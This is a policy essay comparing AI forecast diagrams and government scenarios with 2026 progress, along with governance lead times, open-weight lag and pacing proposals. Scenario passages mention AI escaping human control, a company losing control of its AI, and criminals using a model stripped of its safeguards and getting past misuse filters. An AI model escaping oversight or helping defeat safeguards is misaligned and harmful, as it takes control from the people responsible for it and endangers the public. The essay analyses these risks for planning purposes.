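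If a diagram derived social effects from capability alone, it would have to show the same job losses for both scenarios. A wide margin of error wouldn't fix this, because more capable AI can also go with fewer losses. Augmented Growth has much better AI than Open Frontier, but its displacement score is 2 instead of 3. People there stay involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more rather than to cut staff. Across the whole set, scenarios with a capability score of 1 have displacement scores of 1 or 3, those with a capability score of 3 have 2 or 4, and those with a capability score of 5 have 5.

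These scenarios are invented, so they can't prove that adoption varies this much when capability stays the same. Real companies are better evidence, because they can all buy the same models but differ widely in how much they use them.

Open Frontier also goes against one of the office's rules of thumb, that people will probably use AI less if they don't trust its security. Of the two scenarios, it has the worse security but the higher adoption. But the office adds that many people may use insecure systems anyway, and low prices would give them a reason to.

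The office admits that the scenarios "generally assume that higher capability is likely to drive higher adoption". It reasons that more reliable AI has more uses and that people trust it more. It also accepts that restricted access, laws, organisations or culture could slow the spread of capable AI, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs.

In the five scenarios, adoption is 4 or 5 wherever capability is 3 or more. So none of them shows the future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in which AI improves quickly but most organisations take decades to change.

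This gap has already affected how the Department of Health and Social Care uses the scenarios. The department assumed advanced AI and chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off to test its plans. It reinterpreted adoption as how deeply health services would integrate AI. But the three scenarios it chose have the highest adoption scores, while regulation and safety have made adoption especially slow in health care.

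### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The first British set included the possibility of capable AI that few people used. An annex to the 2026 report matches the old scenarios with the new ones. The table adds the scores for capability and for adoption (called "use" in the first set).

| First set | Capability | Use | Closest scenario in 2026 | Capability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | Slow Burn | 1 | 1 |
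| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | Take-Off | 5 | 4 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | Merged into Take-Off | 5 | 4 |
| None | – | – | Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 |

In the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario, open-source developers release powerful agents in the late 2020s. A few fast-moving groups use them for scientific breakthroughs and cyberattacks, while large, cautious organisations struggle to catch up. The scenario is useful for a government to study because severe harm occurs long before most people have changed how they work. The Government Office for Science merged it into Take-Off because both involve AI that escapes human control, but the merged scenario no longer included the low level of AI use.

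Augmented Growth, a much more hopeful scenario, filled the space. The Government Office for Science had left favourable futures out of the first set because it wanted every scenario to give policymakers a problem to solve. The new edition is meant to balance risks and opportunities better.

The office also revised AI Disrupts the Workforce, the scenario in which automation unsettles the job market. The new version raises adoption from 3 to 5 because widespread job losses would require a great many firms to use AI.

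The capability scores are harder to compare. Open Frontier scores 1 and the "Wild West" scored 3, but Open Frontier's AI isn't necessarily less capable, because the two sets use different scales. In the first set, the lowest score meant AI that mostly answered prompts under human supervision. By 2026, companies were already selling agents that could work for hours, so the office started the scale higher. It also renamed the AI Disappoints scenario because it now thought AI unlikely to "conclusively disappoint" even if progress slowed.

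Slow Burn's score for access is also inconsistent. The annex says it rose from 1 to 2, but the scenario itself lists it as 3.

### Do the lowest paths still hold?

The OECD and the UK government each meant their lowest scenario to show how little AI might improve by 2030. By December 2026, AI had already passed the OECD's lowest scenario on several measures.

If progress had stalled as Hobbs and colleagues describe, the best AI of 2030 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people about four and a half hours. METR later revised the tasks it uses to measure this length, known as the time horizon. The revision lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%, so a fair comparison raises the 2030 limit to about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 probably passed that limit in February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper, and GPT-6 Astra clearly passed it in September, with a horizon of 40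 hours.

In mathematics, too, AI is far beyond the stalled path, on which it can do some university-level work but struggles with new kinds of problem. The paper reports that AI's score on FrontierMath had risen from 2% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Astra has since achieved a near-perfect score on the hardest part of that test, and AI has written proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

These results also come close to the OECD's next path up, in which progress slows. On that path, AI in 2030 reasons like a researcher in mathematics and completes two-day software tasks with a 50% success rate. Counting a day as 24 hours again, two days is about 48 hours, or 74 after adjusting for METR's new tasks. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would get from Astra's 40 hours to 74 around the end of 2026, more than three years early.

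One variant of the stalled path, "AI as a Narrow Tool", looks more like the AI of 2026. In it, AI gets better at mathematics and coding, including proving theorems, but the improvement doesn't carry over to other work. AI's poor results in open-ended research and in designing tests for METR fit that pattern. But AI in this variant can't link many steps together to reach a larger goal, which a model that finishes a working week's software task clearly can do.

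The results don't cover robots, which score 2 on both of the lower paths and could still score 2 in 2030. They also don't rule out a stall that begins now. Hobbs and colleagues mention the possibility that AI advances quickly until 2027 and then stops improving. Any plateau, however, would have to be much higher than the one they drew.

The lowest British trajectory starts from a higher level and has held up better. In it, AI in 2030 outperforms experts where a computer can check the answer, writes nearly all code, and completes tasks in those fields that would take a person days. Astra could already do tasks of that length in September 2026. Skilled people are still better at open-ended work in this trajectory, and AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it. Evidence from late 2026 fits both limits.

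The lowest path doesn't account for AI's mathematical proofs. The Government Office for Science lists software, cybersecurity and optimisation as fields where AI beats experts on that path, and adds mathematics only on the middle one. At the bottom of its capability scale, AI can support discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". People probably chose which problem to work on and checked the proofs, but people still give AI high-level direction on the middle path too, so their involvement doesn't make the proofs fit the lowest one.

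A single capability score can't represent AI that is on the middle path in mathematics but the lowest path in open-ended work. The OECD's nine scores show such differences better, but one score still covers both proving a theorem and solving a practical problem.

AI in 2030 will almost certainly be at least as capable as the lower bounds describe, because companies are unlikely to lose abilities they already have. But AI has largely reached those bounds four years early, so they are of little use to planners, and the OECD's stalled path is no longer a plausible description of 2030.

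Slow Burn's assumptions about social impacts have not failed in the same way. Hospitals and courts could still be using AI cautiously in 2030, with few job losses outside the most exposed professions, even if the AI available to them is far better than the scenario assumes. To test a plan against that future, a department would have to write its own scenario, with capability at 3 or above and adoption at 1.

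## How much time the diagrams leave for governance

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Early on, a government can easily change a technology's course but can't tell what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, businesses and daily life depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. A few rules then could have shaped the whole industry, but the commissioners didn't know which ones people would later want.

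As an example of this dilemma, suppose officials can first foresee a harm in 2026 and it becomes irreversible in 2029. The governance window is then three years. A law that takes four years to prepare and bring into force would take effect in 2030, a year too late, even if work on it started immediately. To finish in time, the government would have had to start in 2025, before anyone could foresee the harm.

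A better forecast would let the government start earlier, slower AI development would push back the 2029 date, and a quicker legislature would need less than four years. Any of these could make up the missing year.

Because the closing date is uncertain, a policy's lead time affects how likely it is to be too late. If work on a law starts in December 2026 and takes three years, for example, the law would take effect in December 2029. Under Lifland's August 2026 forecast, it would have about an even chance of taking effect before the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder arrives. Under Kokotajlo's, the chance would be only a little over one in ten.

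### Windows in the six diagrams

Most of the diagrams show when AI's effects are expected but not how much time there is to prepare for them. The table measures that time from each diagram's publication, because at least its author could foresee the effect by then.

| Diagram | Effect | Window from publication | Left in December 2026 | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two curves | Harm from a typical new technology | 5–7 years, while a law takes 10–15 | None | Stated by Friedman |
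| Hammond's timeline | Courts and regulators fall behind, from 2032 | 8–9 years | 5 years | Inferred |
| *Situational Awareness* | AI takes over AI research, 2027–2028 | 2.5–4.5 years | Up to 2 years | Inferred |
| AI 2027 | A company loses control of its AI, October 2027 | 2.5 years | 10 months | Inferred |
| "AI as Normal Technology" | Most people's work changes | Decades | Decades | Stated, without dates |
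| UK's Transformation Economy | Sudden, large job losses, 2029 | About 3 years | 2–3 years | Inferred |

METR and the OECD don't date any social effects, so readers have to choose one before they can use the charts to estimate how much time is left for governance. One example is companies handing month-long software projects over to AI. On METR's trend, AI would reach an 80% success rate on such projects in early 2028, about a year away.

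Counting from publication is generous, because legislatures rarely act on one essayist's prediction. In Hammond's story, Congress doesn't panic until 2028–2031. If we count from 2028, governments have four years rather than eight or nine. In AI 2027, the government learns about Agent-2 in February 2027 and has eight months until the committee's vote.

The windows also differ because the diagrams show different effects. The dates are closer together for a single effect, such as job losses among office workers. AI 2027 places these in 2028, Transformation Economy in 2029 and Hammond in 2028–2031. Only Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades. A law that takes four years, if started now, would come too late for the first two dates and might come too late for Hammond's.

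The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) argues that the time to govern AI is running out however AI develops. CFG's *The future of AI* tells five stories, each with two endings. The stories vary in how fast AI improves and how many developers control it. A companion analysis, *The closing window for AI governance*, finds rapid social change in all five. CFG expects this because existing systems are already capable enough to change labour markets, democratic institutions and the balance of power between countries. A halt in AI progress would not stop those effects, because people would still be finding uses for the AI they already had.

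The hardest test of this argument is "Plateau", the story in which AI runs into technical limits. In one of its endings, a company builds a much more reliable AI agent in the second half of 2027. Four months later, a rival releases a comparable open-weight model. In December, researchers remove its safeguards without making it less capable, and criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking. In the first half of 2028, governments ban open publication of models that large, but nobody can recall the copies already online.

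The other ending of "Plateau" is less favourable to CFG's argument. Progress slows, most people have time to adapt, and large companies put good defences in place as cybercrime rises. Governments have much longer to act in this ending, so the pace of AI still matters a great deal. CFG makes a good case that no government should wait and see, but its stories don't show that every government is equally short of time.

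### How long laws take

The EU's AI Act provides the most useful real lead time to compare with these windows, because it is a large law about AI with public dates. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, when few people outside the field had heard of large language models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act came into force in August 2024.

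The strictest rules in the EU's AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications or assesses credit. Companies were to follow these rules from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the EU published an amendment, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". It delayed the rules for most of these systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains, and for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices to August 2028.

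| Measure | Work began | Takes effect | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU amendment that postpones the rules | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| EU high-risk rules, original date | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU high-risk rules, new date | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU rules for AI in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
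| UN rules on autonomous weapons | 2013 | Draft text due in late 2028 | At least 15 years |

One reason for the postponement, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. An employer can't easily follow a rule to use "accurate" hiring software until somebody has decided how to measure accuracy. The lead time of a law therefore includes work that legislatures don't do, and faster voting in parliament would not have produced the standards any sooner.

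The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) is more critical in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment postponed the requirements without fixing this problem. The delay is risky if AI keeps improving at its recent pace. With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can complete would grow more than twentyfold during the 16-month postponement.

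International agreements take even longer. Governments discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years before agreeing on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft the text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. Governments could still reject it in 2028.

If someone proposed a law today and it moved as slowly as the AI Act's high-risk rules, it would take effect in July 2033. That is too late for every dated effect in the table of windows. If someone had proposed it when Hammond published his timeline in 2023, it would take effect in 2030, two years before he expects the courts to fall behind.

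Some people now choose which institutions to approach based on how fast those institutions can act. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) says that AI could reach superintelligence by early 2028 and that avoiding catastrophe may require a pause, or something close to one, within 6 to 12 months. He therefore recommends pressuring AI companies and California's government, and would turn to Congress or the White House only after an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face breach. This is sensible if his dates are right, but if they are five years too early, campaigners who follow him will have abandoned slower projects that would have finished in time.

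### From one laboratory to everyone

A second window, for misuse, runs from a capability's first appearance at a leading laboratory until almost anyone can get it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls it an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025).

The buffer exists because training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of performance gets cheaper. A capability that needs a world-class data centre today may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She concludes that governments can't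 keep a given capability from criminals forever without becoming very intrusive, and that they should use the delay to prepare.

Preparing for cyberattacks could mean warning power and water companies and using the best models to improve defensive software before attackers have comparable ones. Preparing for biological weapons could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling masks and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Most of this doesn't require AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) had already argued for more work of this kind, on the grounds that controlling who develops AI becomes harder as developers multiply.

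How long the buffer lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models trail private ones. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap using an index that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open model, he compared the date its weights became public with the date a publicly available private model first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
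|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. This gap is longer than the 64 days in the table only because 29 days had passed since Kimi's weights came out. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, then drops. A single estimate therefore depends on when in this cycle it is made.

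Other methods give similar estimates. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's task lengths and finds that open models lag private ones by about 4.4 months. It also quotes Epoch AI's estimate of four months. In Mozilla's data, the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for private ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's newer estimate of the doubling time for the leading models is 3.6 months, which is shorter than either, so the gap may not be closing.

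All these figures have the same weaknesses. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that every test reflects the period in which it was made and that one fixed set of tests is a poor way to compare models from different years. An average score also can't show when a particular dangerous ability spreads. An open model could be three months behind the leading models overall but level with them at finding software flaws.

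Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. The true buffer would then be longer than his figures, but only people who know about those models could use the extra time. For criminals, however, the buffer may end before any open model catches up, because they can already use a closed model that is on sale if they can get past its misuse filters.

Two to six months is enough to patch known flaws in software that is still maintained, but far too short to replace a hospital's old computers. Many organisations made poor use of the three months between the Five Eyes warning and the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

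Toner starts the buffer at the first clear forecast of a capability, which can come before any laboratory has built it. A reliable forecast six months ahead would turn a four-month lag into ten months of preparation. This is why she values "uplift trials", in which developers test how much a model helps novices with steps towards a weapon. She also favours short delays in releasing open models for the same reason.

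She also says her strategy might fail. Somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Several new threats might also arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval. She does not apply the idea to AI that escapes human control, where the danger begins in the first laboratory, before the model spreads.

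### What a six-week delay buys

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

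The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project had modelled the delay and estimated that it pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

Starting one training run six weeks later delays dangerous AI by only two to three days, because its arrival depends on the whole research programme, which carried on. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers could still design better algorithms, run smaller experiments and improve existing models, with help from the AI they already had. When the large run starts in January, it can use whatever they have learned.

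Suppose that research goes 6% more slowly without the new model than it would have gone with it. A six-week delay then sets research back by about two and a half days, which is 6% of 42 days. This rough calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it shows why a delay sets research back only a little when the missing model is only slightly better than the one it would replace.

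The delay does, though, give Anthropic about six more weeks to build better defences for this model's weights, and nobody can steal the weights before they exist. It is much less help to a government that needs more time to prepare for dangerous AI in general, especially since rival companies don't have to wait.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, also proposed laws on AI development. One would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) put both waits into the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI [artificial superintelligence] by only 126 days*, and Lifland gave estimates for earlier milestones.

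| Measure | What it postpones | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
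| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

A 14-day wait postpones distant milestones more than a single six-week delay because it applies to every new AI model. Each model starts helping later, so its successor arrives later, and the lost days add up. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same model, so any error in it would affect both. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the 60–90-day rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

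Even 126 days is shorter than every lead time in the earlier table. For the law that was a year late, it would make up about a third of the delay. The extra time would help more against misuse, where the whole buffer may last only a few months, if the slowdown applied to the spread of models as well as their development.

Writers disagree about how much delay would be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wants to slow capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock reply that his proposals would gain less than a year. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants AI research to pause while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly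 because authoritarian states might get ahead.

Slowing the leaders by a day would not necessarily shorten their lead by a day, because companies that learn from the leaders' models would have less to learn from. But a follower with its own ideas would gain on them. Simulating a single laboratory cannot show how other countries would respond.

Extra time also helps little unless somebody uses it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the Hugging Face breach that companies might have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A laboratory that delays its model gives a water company time to update its software, but can't make the company do it.

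### Dates and triggers

The AI Act's high-risk rules had a fixed starting date, but the standards were late, so the EU had to change the law to avoid enforcing rules that companies couldn't follow. Under the Commission's more flexible draft of the amendment, the rules would have started a set number of months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. This gives companies certainty, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose in 2027 between changing the law again and enforcing rules that companies can't follow.

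The draft rule has a trigger, an observable event that puts it into effect. In a report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reconsidering plans about AI. For example, they say governments should revise any plan that assumes AGI is far off if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Triggers depend on what happens rather than on a forecast, so they work whether AI advances quickly or slowly. A government that expected slow progress and tied a safety rule to 2030 could be years late. But somebody has to define the triggering event precisely, because small differences in the definition can move the date by months. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish 40-hour software tasks half the time. If task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, AI will finish tasks of two working weeks half the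 time by around the start of 2027. If the rule requires success four times out of five, the date moves to about autumn 2027, a difference longer than the entire open-weight lag.

Someone also has to be able to observe the event. Companies know how much of their research AI does, but METR could publish only part of its evidence on Anthropic. Sarma and colleagues therefore want companies to adopt standard ways of measuring that share and governments to help them share the results. They admit that companies may be reluctant to go first. To apply security rules, officials would need to test a model before its release, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists.

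OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a trigger based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help but prefer other methods. A number is harder to dispute than a company's written case that its model is safe, but developers could still cheat. For example, a model trained never to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weak, though it would be almost as capable as before. Pachocki warns that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture progress made after pretraining.

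Sarma and colleagues advise against making the response to a trigger automatic. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests that were supposed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Experts argued about what each result meant, and the right response depended on circumstances that nobody had foreseen. Sarma and colleagues would rather use such events to restart a discussion that officials have already prepared for. But discussions can take too long. After the Five Eyes warning, another round of meetings could have used up all three months.

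A trigger also can't shorten the work that has to follow it. Sarma and colleagues would let observed job losses start extra support for workers, but they point out that retraining centres and better unemployment insurance take years to set up. If Congress waits until layoffs start to draft a programme that takes four years to set up, the help arrives four years later. A trigger could release money within weeks if Congress had already passed the law and built the payment system. Triggers are therefore best used to activate programmes that are already set up, so governments have to do most of the work based on a forecast.

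### Too early or too late

Preparing based on a forecast sometimes means preparing for things that don't happen. As a simple starting point, if a late response would cost $100 billion more than a timely one, and there is a 5% chance each year that the harm arrives before the response is ready, then waiting costs an average of $5 billion a year. Preparation that costs less than that per year is worth buying, even though the harm won't arrive in most years.

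Nobody knows either number for AI, and the method fails when the possible loss is extreme. If that loss is human extinction, even a tiny probability appears to justify any amount of spending. Sarma and colleagues make this objection to the common argument that overpreparing is always the less harmful mistake. They add that acting too early does real harm that is easy to miss. A bad rule may force small companies to close because, unlike large ones, they can't afford lawyers to help them comply. Restrictions can also block defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that people give up on because of them.

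The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes how burdensome drastic controls can become. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was possible because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Toner's comparison suggests that controls on a fixed AI capability would be more burdensome and less effective.

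The harms of acting too late are easier to picture. Attackers find software flaws before anyone fixes them, and a laid-off worker may lose her home before a retraining course exists. A government can compensate workers for lost wages later, but it can't withdraw an open-weight model from the internet or undo a loss of control over AI. Officials should give the shorter forecasts more weight when planning for irreversible harms, even if they think the longer ones are more likely.

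Some measures do little harm if they turn out to be premature. A government that hires people who can test AI models, or pays for better monitoring of disease outbreaks, benefits whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050. But a ban on open-weight models would deprive hospitals and small companies of cheap AI from the first day, so it needs much stronger evidence that the danger is close.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. CFG worried that the AI Act was premature, would tie Europe to the wrong approach and would be difficult to amend. The amendment took eight months from proposal to law, compared with more than three years for the Act itself. But it mainly changed dates, and Raposo complains that it left the demanding rules in place. The EU can quickly postpone a rule it finds too hard to apply, but it has yet to show that it can quickly replace one that turns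 out to be wrong.

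## What the diagrams share and the criticisms of the method

The six diagrams use different axes and often date different events. The table compares them on the points that matter most to someone who wants to use one.

| Diagram | Vertical axis | Dates for agents and AGI | What ties impact to capability | How it shows uncertainty | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two curves | "Change", without units | None | The gap between the curves | It doesn't | No |
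| Hammond's timeline | None (prose) | Weak agents 2024–2027; human-level AI 2029 | Lower transaction costs | Four-year periods on one path | Partly |
| *Situational Awareness* and METR's chart | Effective compute; task length | AGI by 2027; METR gives no date | AI workers that need no integration; METR has no link | METR gives confidence intervals | METR's trend, but not the school ages |
| AI 2027 | Many, from gigawatts to approval ratings | Unreliable agents mid-2025; superhuman coder March 2027; superintelligence December 2027 | Who has access to each model | Two endings; a fivefold range in a box | Mostly |
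| "AI as Normal Technology" | None (stages in order) | None | Adoption, then changes to organisations and laws | It doesn't | Only over decades |
| OECD and UK scenarios | Ratings from 1 to 5; the OECD also uses task length | Depend on the path | The UK rates adoption and job losses separately; the OECD says little | Four or five paths without odds | Capabilities, yes |

All six diagrams show technology changing first and society changing in response. The technical side is also much better supported than the social side. Nearly all the measurements concern computing power, test scores or task length, while most of the predicted social effects are based on judgement.

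### Pace and lag

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how fast AI improves and how long its effects take to follow. In *Situational Awareness* and AI 2027, AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2028, while in the slowest government scenarios people still do most open-ended work in 2030. In AI 2027 and the UK's Transformation Economy, large job losses follow within about a year of AI being able to do most office work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to take decades, even if AI improves quickly.

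Adding the lag to the date of the capability gives the date of the impact. If AI can do most office work in 2028 and companies take nine years to reorganise around it, large job losses come in 2037. They also come in 2037 if AI reaches that level in 2035 and companies take two years. A labour ministry would get very different warnings in the two cases. With the nine-year lag, officials would watch capable AI have little effect on jobs for most of a decade, and might conclude that the danger had passed.

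Forecasts of economic growth vary for the same reasons, as the comparison in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) shows. Aschenbrenner thought growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. At 30%, the economy would be almost fourteen times as large after ten years. Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption could leave world output 7% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be. In the main scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, a chart of economic output would give no warning, because "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

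Outside the expert literature, people may disagree more about how fast AI will advance than about how long its social effects will lag behind. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the expectations of American adults with those of Anthropic staff. More than half the staff thought AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers thought the same about their own jobs. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

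### Two questions, 69 years apart

Forecasts of when AI will reach human level can differ by decades depending on how the question is framed. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116.

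This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do everything a nurse does, it is hard to see why it would take another 69 years before they could do a nurse's job. The lag between capability and use can't explain the gap, because respondents to both questions were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe the later date as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment".

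Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but it may have been the order of the questions. Researchers asked about occupations had first estimated when four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and had also named a job they thought would be among the last automated. After thinking about the hardest cases, they may have chosen later dates for the automation of all jobs.

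A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. The survey asked half the researchers for the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of being reached, and the other half for the chance of reaching it by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's forecasts reached 50% in 2040 and the second's in 2057. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the questions about tasks and occupations and finds that the median expert gave only a 20% chance by 2048. Someone drawing a timeline could therefore mark human-level AI at 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 and accurately cite the same survey for any of them.

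The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since the researchers answered it before developers had released reasoning models or useful agents. More recent forecasts give much earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report one from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the writer Benjamin Todd updated in October 2026, gives his own estimate and those of company leaders such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

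| Forecast made | By | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Early 2026 | Metaculus users | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
| June 2026 | Demis Hassabis | AGI | A few years away |
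| October 2026 | Benjamin Todd | AI does almost all cognitive tasks better than people | More than 50% by 2035 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably 2027 |

The dates in the table are for different events, so the table exaggerates how far opinion has moved. Metaculus, for example, uses a less demanding definition of AGI than many others, which makes its date earlier. Answers to the same question over time are safer to compare, and these have also moved earlier. The Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020. The researchers' date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 a year later.

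Sceptics sometimes say that AGI is always about twenty years away. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of older predictions, which found that forecasters tended to expect AGI in 15 to 25 years, whenever they were writing. Surveys of AI researchers don't fit this pattern well, since the expected wait fell from about 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

### Who expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a company leader predicted something within six months, a person who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

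| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's task horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
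| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters: no | No |

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, though his forecasts for AI's test scores were well above average.

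Todd says he underestimated AI progress partly because he had to choose between two trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the two, but AI followed the faster one. A diagram that draws one line midway between two plausible paths has the same weakness, because it can show a future that matches neither path.

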